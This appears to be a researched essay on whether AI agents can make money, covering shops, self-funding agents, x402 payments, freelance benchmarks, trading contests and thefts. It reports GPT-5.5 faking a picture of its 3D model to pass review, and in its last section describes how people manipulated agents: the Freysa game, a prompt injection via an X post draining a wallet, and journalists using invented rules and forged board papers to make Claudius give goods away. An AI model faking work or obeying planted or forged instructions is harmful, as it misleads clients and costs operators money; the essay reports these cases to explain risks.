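Andon Market's biggest problem is that it pays $7,500 a month to sell seven items a day. Andon Labs is responsible for the boutique and its lease, but Luna ordered much of the stock from Amazon, where customers could have bought it themselves. Luna has since had better ideas, such as letting local artists and traders sell ceramics, tea and children's books in the shop, and holding craft evenings. More of this might double or triple sales, but the shop needs six times its current sales just to cover rent and model fees, which would be hard for an excellent human manager to achieve too.

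Nobody has run the same shop with a human manager for comparison. New shops often lose money in their first year, and a person given the same lease might well have lost as much. The two shops' losses are therefore only weak evidence that the AI made the businesses fail.

There is little sign so far that capable agents avoid bad businesses when people let them choose. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets AI systems invent their own businesses, and the businesses on display in early December 2026 had made at most four sales each, all at a loss. Better models may improve at choosing a business, since that is also a matter of judgment. But they will get less practice at it than at pricing drinks, because a bad business idea can take months to fail, while a bad price shows up in a day's sales.

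Vending avoids much of this difficulty because the customers are already in the building and the choice of goods is simple. But a vending machine is a very small business. At the best simulated result, about $15,000 a year per machine, an agent would need about 670 machines to make $10 million a year. Copies of the same agent could probably manage them all, but each machine would need its own location and customers, and a person to fill it.

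## Who buys from an agent, and how far that demand stretches

An agent that sells software or writing online needs no machines, premises or staff to restock goods, and each extra copy of its product costs almost nothing to make, but it still needs customers. In 2026, several people told agents to support themselves by earning money online. The agents generally made many products but sold very few.

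### Agents told to pay for themselves

The most useful record is a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects. In August 2026 an operator in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet and the sole job of paying for itself. Over a month, the wallet went from $21.50 to $22.61 in USDC, a stablecoin (a token designed to stay worth one dollar), so the agent made $1.11. The server cost about $10 a day, or $300 for the month. The operator describes the agent as roughly 125 times short of covering its costs, but $300 is closer to 270 times what it earned.

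The agent's work seems to have been decent. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are prizes people offer for completing a set task. Nobody rejected any of them, and two won first place, one against 128 people. All of the $1.11 came from bounties, and the agent never found a customer of its own.

The operator doesn't explain why two first places paid so little. Some submissions that weren't rejected may not have been read. The operator admits that a single agent can't show whether agents are unable to earn a living or whether this one just wasn't good enough. The proposal, much of which the agent drafted, asks for $8,000 to continue the experiment, and nobody had bid.

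Operators' diaries are weaker evidence, because a good story benefits the writer and nobody checks the figures, but they mostly agree with each other. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) describes an agent that had no budget and ran every two hours on a tiny server. It earned nothing in its first 23 days. Many of the sites where it might have found customers blocked automated sign-ups, and Hacker News hid all its comments for a week.

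The agent then moved to Apify, a marketplace for scrapers, which are programs that collect data from websites. It published 42 scrapers and wrote 479 articles to advertise them. On 7 April, after more than 200 runs, it made its first $6.74, all from one scraper. The operator counts $6.66 of this as profit, but that figure excludes the cost of running the agent.

Other diaries record similar sums. *I am an autonomous AI agent* reports two sales in ten weeks, for $54 in total. In *Day 10*, the agent Jarvis had a target of $500 in 60 days. By the tenth day it had two subscribers, no revenue and six products, including a $97 guide to building a business with an AI agent.

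agenthustler concludes that an agent should sell where people are already shopping. This is sensible advice, but it isn't enough, since the operator in Poland also had 12 programs on Apify and not one user. The agents that made hundreds or thousands of dollars, such as Earendel and Felix, had publicity that these agents lacked.

### The market in which agents pay for services

If people won't buy from an agent, perhaps other agents will. The main system for this is x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 to let software pay for web services. A purchase works like this:

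1. An agent asks a server for something, such as a web search.
2. The server replies with a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment, nearly always in USDC.
4. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, puts the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee.
5. The server delivers the result.

Nobody has to open an account or approve the purchase, and the price can be a fraction of a cent, which would be impractical on a credit card with a fixed fee of 30 cents.

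*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in October that Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchains, had counted 138 million payments on the Base blockchain. Of these, 87% were for ten cents or less, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). With other blockchains included, the total is more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, or about 30 cents each on average.

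TRM Labs, another analysis company, found $52.7 million across 198.9 million payments on three blockchains. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, its analyst Hodge (2026) tried to work out how much of this came from purchases by AI agents. He first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

Separating agents from ordinary scripts was harder, because the two leave identical records. Hodge's loose test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. His strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. About 0.6% of the remaining money passed the strict test and 7.5% passed the loose one, or about $154,000 and $1.9 million over some sixteen months. The true figure could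 be higher, because an agent that buys the same report at the same price every hour would fail both tests.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, instead traced where the money went in 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days. They grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, mostly because they shared a source of funds, and checked whether payments left the group. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a group of linked wallets.

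In one case, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. Such payments cost the payer almost nothing because facilitators cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce the entire count of 136.7 million for about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

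At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million that changed hands could have been genuine, and only $187,861 is known to have reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The rest of the $20.3 million went to addresses that could belong to private services or to anyone else.

### Why the totals differ

Some counts are far larger or smaller than these. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that total for August 2026 alone, while *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports only $639,049 on Base in the 30 days to early August.

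| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Grigera Naón, citing Chainalysis | Base, to September 2026 | 138 million | not broken out |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Bitquery | five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
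| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
| Manifund | listed services, 30 days to 21 August 2026 | not counted | about $32,000 |

Bitquery's total is so high because it includes every payment that uses the same kind of signature as x402. One program that moves money between blockchains, and has nothing to do with agents, accounts for 88% of the $2.59 billion.

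The Manifund figure is low because the operator counted only services in the public x402 registry, which had 15,155 listings that day. Jin and colleagues counted payments to any address, and their total for an overlapping month is about twenty times larger. The gap fits Ling and colleagues' finding that little of the money reaches listed services.

The Chainalysis count is harder to reconcile with the others. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments through June, and Base added roughly ten million a month after that, so Chainalysis must be using a narrower definition. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of just $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments.

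Sellers' takings are a better guide to what an agent could earn than any of these totals. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, or about five sellers for every buyer. The median seller on Base collected $2.50 in August, according to Bitquery. The median service in the public registry made two cents a month, and 68% of the money spent there went to one service selling gift cards, which are mainly used to buy things from ordinary shops.

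Fewer than 6% of July's sellers on Base received anything in August, but of the 95 that had taken at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still trading. These may be real businesses with regular customers, although given Ling and colleagues' results, at least some of those customers are probably the sellers' own wallets.

Even a monopoly would not be worth much yet. At the rate Jin and colleagues measured, all x402 payments on Base total about $7.7 million a year, including the fake ones. The market could grow quickly, since it is less than two years old, but agents' own spending shows little sign of this so far. Hodge puts that spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month through 2026.

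Agents can't create this demand by trading among themselves, because their money has to come from outside. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put six AI agents at a time in a simulated world where they had to spend "energy" each day to stay active. In the only world without paid work, the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing to each other. In 12 worlds where they could earn energy by solving security puzzles, they made 86 transfers, including loans. A single world without work makes this a small experiment, but the same logic applies to x402, where an agent buys a web search because its operator wants something done and has put money in its wallet.

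### What agents could earn on freelance jobs

People already spend much more on freelancers than agents spend on each other. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests how much freelance work an agent could do. It consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the projects cost $143,991 in total.

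Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human experts then compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the test came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By then the agents also had better tools, including a second agent that criticised the work before submission. Stronger models have come out since July, so the best score is probably already higher than 15.8%.

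At that rate, an agent might make a small profit or a small loss. The average project cost about $600, so an agent that attempted every project would earn 15.8% of that, or about $95 per attempt, if the projects it completed were no cheaper than the ones it failed. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, though most projects didn't reach that limit.

An agent could do better by choosing its jobs. Early agents were relatively good at sound effects, logos and reports, for example, and bad at most other things. Success rates don't fall on projects that take humans longer, so an agent wouldn't need to avoid projects just because they are long.

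But the agent would also have to check whether its work is good enough to send, and the Center for AI Safety found that AI is bad at this. The AI judge it built to replace human experts approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the experts approved 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge approved was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge can only notice by opening the model itself. A freelancer who sends clients work like this will soon have very poor ratings.

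The test also leaves out the part that the self-funding agents found hardest: finding a client, agreeing on a price and working out what the client wants. Scale Labs excluded projects that need direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

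Even if an agent could do all of this, earning $10 million a year at $200 a job would take 50,000 jobs, or 137 a day. Copies of the agent could easily do that much work, but it is unclear whether anyone would still pay $200 a job.

### When every seller can rent the same model

Most agents run on models that anyone can rent, and a popular argument is that this will keep the agents' profits close to zero. If one agent can do a $200 job for $10 in model fees, other operators will set up the same agent and undercut each other until the price barely covers the fees. Clients will then get cheap work, and the model's owner will collect the fees.

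The arithmetic is simple. If each attempt costs c, and the client pays only for successful work, which happens with probability p, then the lowest price at which a seller breaks even is

c / p

An agent that pays $10 in fees per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time breaks even at $20 per successful job. If a better model raises the success rate to 90% at the same cost, the break-even price falls to about $11. Competition pushes the market price down with it, so the agents still make no profit.

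This is a reason to doubt that agents' earnings will rise in step with their ability. Another is that clients can rent the same models. An agent that reliably does a job for $11 has to compete with the chatbot that many clients already pay for.

There is some evidence for this from human freelancers. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, and their hourly rates became more useful. These changes are small and come from people rather than agents, but their direction fits the argument.

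Demand can also grow. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have an interest in this result, but it is plausible, because clients often ask for a bigger job when part of it becomes cheap.

Agent marketplaces without buyers support the competition argument less than they seem to. The operator in Poland found one, OpenTask, where 290 agents offered services but no contract had ever been made. Competition lowers prices when buyers choose between sellers, and OpenTask had no buyers. This suggests that the agents were offering things nobody wanted, or that potential buyers didn't know the site existed.

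### Where the money goes instead

People do spend heavily on AI. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. That is about $7.7 million an hour, so Anthropic needs less than seven hours to take in the full $52.7 million that TRM Labs found on x402.

This money isn't evidence that agents can get rich, because Anthropic's customers pay the company to use its models, and the models have no claim on that income. Some agents' earnings also go to model owners. Chainalysis found that the largest category of x402 spending was running AI models, according to FintecDaily, so an agent that sells a service may pay much of what it earns to a model's owner.

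Even the model owners don't keep all of the gain. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter and mainly blamed expensive contracts for computing power. Model companies also compete with each other, and some of the gain goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

Companies that build products on other companies' models also bring in substantial revenue. Sacra's *$10M/year clawd-ification of Zapier* estimates that Replit, which sells a tool for building apps, had annualized revenue of $525 million in April 2026. It puts Manus at $127 million in 2025. These are an investment researcher's estimates of revenue before model fees, which could take up most of it.

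Manus's agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet customers were paying for it at a rate of over $100 million a year. Presumably they used it for easier tasks, checked its work and fixed the mistakes themselves. Renting out an unreliable agent can evidently be a good business long before the agent could cover its costs by selling finished work.

### How an agent could keep a margin

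The competition argument assumes that all sellers are much the same, so it may not apply to an agent that differs from its rivals. If rivals again succeed half the time and have to charge $20, an agent with a private method that succeeds 90% of the time breaks even at about $11. It can charge just under $20, win all the customers it can handle, and keep nearly $9 per job.

An agent would have this kind of advantage if it ran on a model that nobody else could rent. Such leads don't seem to last long. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, and even the third-best model in July 2026 beat every model tested before that round. But a short lead can still be valuable, since $9 a job at 1,000 jobs a day comes to more than $2 million in eight months. A system far ahead of its rivals might also do work that no competitor could do, and could then charge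 up to what the work was worth to the client.

An agent's own product would help it for longer if other agents couldn't easily copy it. Scrapers and prompt collections are easy to copy, and if one agent can write 42 scrapers in three weeks, others probably can too. Private data, a trusted name, or customers who would find switching inconvenient are harder to reproduce. Human businesses often survive on such advantages, even though their competitors can buy the same flour or rent a similar office.

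Most of these advantages take time to build, and someone has to pay the agent's bills in the meantime. The agent in Poland was losing about $10 a day. Almost any operator could afford to lose that much for a year, so thousands of others could do the same.

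## Trading gains and why they shrink with size

An agent that trades needs no customers, unlike one that sells. If it can predict prices slightly better than other traders, it can start with a small gift of money, reinvest its profits and grow. Trading therefore looks like the most direct way to turn intelligence into capital, and since late 2025 several groups have tested with real money whether language models can make money this way.

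### Alpha Arena

The research company Nof1 runs the best-known test, Alpha Arena. In its first season, which began on 18 October 2025, six models each got $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, an exchange for cryptocurrency derivatives (contracts whose value follows a coin's price). The models worked from numerical market data and no person intervened, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. After 17 days they had these balances, which ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* attributes to Nof1's founder:

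| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a slightly larger loss for GPT-5, of more than 62%. Together the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, which is probably the source of the $42,400 that Yu and colleagues list for the contest.

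The next season, 1.5, moved to US stocks and ran for two weeks, ending on 3 December. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 finished with about $11,060 and was the only one of eight models to make a profit. Qwen and DeepSeek, the two winners in the first season, each lost about 40%, according to Aigazine. Finviz relies on a post on X and Aigazine is a weak source, so these figures are approximate. But if they are even roughly right, neither of the first season's winners repeated its success.

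### What a few weeks of returns can prove

A few weeks of returns prove very little. Suppose a trader has no skill, and its account typically moves up or down by 5% a day, which is plausible for bets on cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Random daily moves partly cancel out, so the typical move over n days is

5% × √n

or about 21% over 17 days. This trader would match Qwen's 22% gain about one time in seven. Among six such traders acting independently, there is a 60% chance that at least one would.

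Real skill is also hard to detect. An edge of 0.1% a day would grow an account by 44% a year, but if the account typically moved by 5% a day, the accumulated edge would take 10,000 days to reach twice the typical random move over the same period. If the account moved by 1% a day, it would take 400 days.

The contest's own results are about as noisy. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point in the first season but finished $489 ahead. Grok 4.20 won season 1.5, but most of its gain came from one of its four accounts. The accounts, which traded under different sets of rules, returned 34.59%, 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%, according to Aigazine.

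### Thousands of agents instead of six

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed far more agents. Their lab built two trading platforms on which users set up their own agents with sliders and written instructions. On the first, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins with real money for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16.2% made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Conditions were harsh, since every trade cost 2.3% in fees and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

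On the second, less harsh platform, agents traded on Hyperliquid at live prices from June to August 2026, mostly with imaginary money. They made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human amateurs on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the people. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may overstate how well people do, but the agents lost money even before fees.

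Many of the losses came from bad risk management. The agents typically borrowed to make their bets five times larger, whether the market was calm or volatile. About 43% of their positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day, and the agents closed nearly half of those at a loss. A simple rule that automatically sold at a fixed loss or gain improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but the fleet was still unprofitable because the agents couldn't predict which way prices would go.

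A better model might not have helped. Barton and colleagues gave three leading models the same 416 situations from the platform's records and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as Qwen3.7-plus. The situations covered only seven days, so differences could still appear over a longer period. The lab had good reason to want a profitable product, which makes its report of losses more believable.

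Yu and colleagues summarise one benchmark in which most agents failed to beat buy-and-hold (buying an asset and keeping it) on large US stocks over four months, and another in which general intelligence didn't translate into trading ability. *When Agents Trade* (2025), however, found that agents in live markets often beat buy-and-hold. Its best result, a 40.83% return on Tesla shares, is likely to be partly luck because it was the best of many combinations of agent, model and asset.

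Live tests are at least better than backtests, which run a strategy on old prices. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) warns that backtests are prone to information leaks. A language model may have learned during training what happened to a stock, which would make it look better at forecasting than it is.

### Forecasting skill and prediction markets

AI systems have become much better at forecasting events such as elections. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a statistical tie. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*,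 de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

A bot can forecast as well as the experts and still make no money. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 60%. A bot that also estimates 60% has no reason to buy or sell. To profit, it needs an estimate that is closer to the truth than the price, by enough to cover fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, which is often 2 to 5 cents.

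Few forecasters beat the market price. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) then compared 527 entries on the same benchmark with the market prices that forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models would have scored better by copying the price.

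But these scores are averages over every question, while a trader can pick the few questions where the price looks wrong. A bot that is worse than the market overall could still make money that way.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real money, giving six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16% and 30.8%. Grok 4.20, which had won Alpha Arena a month earlier, was up 15.5% in early February but finished down 20%. The models lost much less on Polymarket, a rival market where they could search for their own bets, with an average return of −1.1% over four weeks. One model had no losses there because it never traded.

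People lose money on Kalshi too. Most end up trading against professionals, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) points out. The models in Prediction Arena also decided how much to bet. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) argues that ordinary software should make that decision instead and enforce limits the model can't override.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also reports two founders' claims of large profits. One, who founded an AI forecasting company, says his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other says his company is beating the stock market by 25%. Both have something to sell, and neither account comes with trading records. The author still believes them, and their claims are compatible with Prediction Arena's results, because a specialised system that scans hundreds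 of markets may do much better than a standard model with a search tool.

Another seven months like the first seven would have turned the Kalshi founder's $2 million into more than $100 billion. When asked whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for what was left. Yet $2 million is tiny next to Kalshi's trading volume, which *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of that volume is evidently not easy money. Astral Codex Ten explains that when a price is wrong, a trader may be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before it corrects itself.

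### Why a small edge does not scale

Buying pushes a price up, so a large buyer pays more than the price that made the trade attractive. This is called price impact. A common approximation is that it grows with the square root of the trade's share of the day's volume. Suppose an agent has found an asset that is 2% too cheap, and the price impact is

5% × √(trade / daily volume)

In a market with $1 million of daily volume, the agent's profit depends on the size of its trade as follows.

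| Trade | Price impact | Edge left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | $150 |
| $71,000 | 1.33% | 0.67% | about $470 |
| $100,000 | 1.58% | 0.42% | about $420 |
| $160,000 | 2% | none | $0 |
| $250,000 | 2.5% | −0.5% | −$1,250 |

The most profitable trade is about 7% of daily volume, and at that size price impact removes two-thirds of the edge. An agent with $10 million would make no more from this opportunity than an agent with $71,000. In a market with $1 billion of daily volume, the most profitable trade is $71 million and earns about $470,000.

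For an edge e, an impact coefficient k (5% here) and a daily volume V, the largest possible profit is

4e³V / 27k²

Profit therefore rises with the cube of the edge. Doubling the edge to 4% multiplies the best profit by eight, to about $3,800 in the small market, so a modest improvement in skill could raise profit a lot. If the edge in the billion-dollar market is only 0.2%, the agent makes $470 there, the same as in the small market. Edges are usually smaller in large markets because more people are looking for them.

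Many crypto agents traded in small markets, where this problem is worst. Yu and colleagues found that agents' treasuries consisted mostly of tokens with market capitalisations under $10 million, and that the agents' own trades moved the prices.

### Skill, fund size and vanishing returns

Human fund managers also find it harder to earn high returns as their funds grow. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, used this to explain why funds that have beaten the market usually stop doing so. In their model, some managers are skilled, but each extra dollar is harder to invest well. Investors send money to funds with good results until those funds are too big to beat the market after fees.

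Suppose a manager can beat the market by 10% on a small sum, and the advantage falls by one percentage point for every $100 million in the fund. The manager charges 1% a year. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $900 million, when the remaining advantage is 1%, the same as the fee. The investors now do no better than the market, while the manager collects $9 million a year.

An agent trading only its own money would stop adding to its investment sooner. Its yearly gain over the market would peak at $25 million, when it had $500 million invested and beat the market by 5%. It could reinvest its profits up to that size, but investing more would reduce the gain. A skilled agent can therefore earn poor returns on a large fund, and high returns on $10,000 don't show what an agent could earn on $10 million.

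An investment service can also earn fees without any trading edge. Robo-advisers, which invest people's savings automatically, are the clearest example. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten largest managed over $350 billion in 2024. But that money belongs to the customers, and the fees go to firms such as Vanguard.

### Trading against a predictable agent

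If other traders know what an agent is about to buy, they can buy it first. For example, an agent might be about to spend $50,000 in a constant-product pool that holds 10 million tokens and $1 million.

1. Another trader spends $50,000 first and gets about 476,000 tokens.
2. The agent spends its $50,000 at the higher price and gets about 433,000 tokens, 9% fewer than it would have got otherwise.
3. The other trader sells and receives about $54,750, a profit of $4,750 before fees.

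This is called a sandwich attack, and here it costs the agent far more than a 2% edge would have earned. The agent can defend itself by setting a maximum price and cancelling the trade if someone pushes the price above it. Fábrega and colleagues proved that this works perfectly if the agent and the attacker meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, the attacker can threaten to spoil every future trade unless the agent accepts a worse price. Spoiling trades costs the attacker money, so the threat works only if the attacker can commit to it in advance, perhaps through a program on the blockchain.

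In a simulation using a year of real data from the exchange Uniswap, even a trader with perfect knowledge of future prices could lose significant profit when an attacker learned only whether the trader was about to buy or sell.

The proof is about predictable trades, though Yu and colleagues take it as a warning about visible wallets. A public wallet shows an agent's past trades, which help an attacker only if they can be used to predict the next one. Agents built on rented models may be especially easy to predict, since anyone who learns the instructions can run a copy and see what it would buy. Secrecy helps, but it also lets an insider who knows the strategy trade ahead of the agent's investors without their noticing.

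### Large markets and many strategies

These limits are much higher for a trader who works in many markets at once. A thousand separate markets with $1 million of volume each offer as much profit as one market with $1 billion of volume and the same edge, and an AI system could watch all of them. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (Zuckerman, 2019) reports that Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, a human-run fund that trades in many markets by computer model, averaged returns of 66% a year before fees over three decades and made more than $100 billion. But Renaissance has kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out profits, because its strategies would earn a lower return on a larger sum.

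Copies of one model won't necessarily trade differently from each other. On Barton and colleagues' first platform, where every agent ran on the same model, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Agents that buy together like this are effectively one large trader, and they drive up the price for each other.

Price impact alone would not stop an agent from reaching tens of millions of dollars. With a perfectly reliable 2% edge in billion-dollar markets, an agent could turn $50,000 into $10 million in about 300 trades, even after price impact. Finding such an edge 300 times would be harder, because the agent would compete in those markets with professional firms that have better data and can rent the same models or train their own. Astral Codex Ten notes that one of these firms, Jane Street, is building its own data centre.

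## Theft, manipulation and irreversible mistakes

An agent also has to keep the money it makes, which gets harder as its balance grows. Agents are convenient targets for thieves because anyone can look up the balance of a known crypto wallet, and the agent answers strangers at any hour and may be able to send money without approval. Between 2024 and 2026, several agents lost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, at least on paper.

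### Why the money rarely comes back

If a thief uses a stolen credit card, the owner can dispute the charge and the bank can reverse it. No single party can reverse an ordinary blockchain payment. The computers that maintain the ledger check only that the payment carries a valid signature from the wallet's private key, so a payment to a swindler goes through if the agent signs it. To reverse it, the operators of most of those computers would have to agree to rewrite the ledger's history, which they don't do for ordinary victims. The owner usually has to rely on the recipient to send the money back. Exchanges and the companies that issue stablecoins can sometimes freeze stolen funds, but only if they act before the thief has moved or swapped them.

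Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. People mostly don't have this weakness. A bank clerk who opens a letter saying "pay the bearer $10,000" knows that the letter didn't come from the manager. A language model receives its operator's instructions, web pages and strangers' messages all as text. Developers train models to tell instructions from other text, but the models sometimes fail.

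### The Freysa game

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa invited the public to try to persuade it to release a pot of cryptocurrency that it had been instructed never to give away. The first message cost $10, and each further message cost 0.78% more than the one before. 70% of each fee went into the pot. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player persuaded Freysa to release $47,316, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

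Players also won the next two games, as The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* reports, and the three prizes totaled just over $81,000. The third game is poor evidence about guarding money, because players had to get Freysa to say "I love you".

The players as a group lost money on the first game. They paid between $53,000 and $68,000 in fees, depending on whether the estimate uses the price schedule or the size of the prize, so the money Freysa gave away was mostly their own. Charging for messages protected the developers well, though not the prize pool. But an agent that needs customers or donors can't charge them hundreds of dollars to send a message.

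### Thefts from working agents

On 18 March 2025 AIXBT, the agent that posts trading tips, sent about 55 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. Its maintainer blamed a break-in to the agent's control panel and said that nobody had manipulated the agent, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). But the agent made the payment after two malicious replies on social media, and no detailed technical account had appeared when The Block published its story. The maintainer also had a reason to prefer the break-in explanation, since the project's token would be hard to sell if people thought the agent was easy to manipulate. The token fell by more than 21% that day.

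If the maintainer was right, a better model would not have prevented the loss. An agent's wallet is only as safe as the software, passwords and people around it, many of which stay the same when the operator switches models. The loss was also large for the project, about thirty times the $3,393 that Yu and colleagues found in AIXBT's wallet eight months later.

A case from 2026 looks more clearly like prompt injection. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker used a message on X to trick two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into sending 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet on the Base blockchain. The entry is a short AI-written summary and a weak source. It gives the tokens' quoted value as $150,000 to $200,000, but selling them all might have raised much less.

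### The newsroom test

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic provided The Wall Street Journal's newsroom with a vending machine run by its shopkeeping agent, Claudius. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, describes the next three weeks in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima published in English.

The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already an old model. It followed its rules while only a few people were talking to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to hold a giveaway. Another invented a company rule about revealing people's identities in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000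 in debt, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic brought in a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the agent Seymour Cash as its manager. It held out for a while, until a reporter produced forged papers in which the company's board suspended Seymour's authority and all profit-making. Claudius told Seymour, who eventually accepted the news, and everything was free again.

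The two versions were unusually easy to fool. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and its staff told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the one its customers use. They also thought the long conversations might have filled the context window, making the agents lose track of their original instructions. Anthropic's own employees had used equally inventive tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Another made an unsupported claim about a vote on the manager agent's name, after which Claudius announced that a colleague was the new chief executive.

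The newsroom test involved tiny sums, but it is worrying because the reporters had almost nothing to gain. If each of those 140 messages took two minutes, one journalist spent nearly five hours getting free snacks. People will evidently attack an agent for fun, and an agent trying to become famous will meet many such people.

### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and told it to make $1 million. Strangers soon created a memecoin named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply. It began regularly sending small amounts of the coin, along with insults, to people who asked for help.

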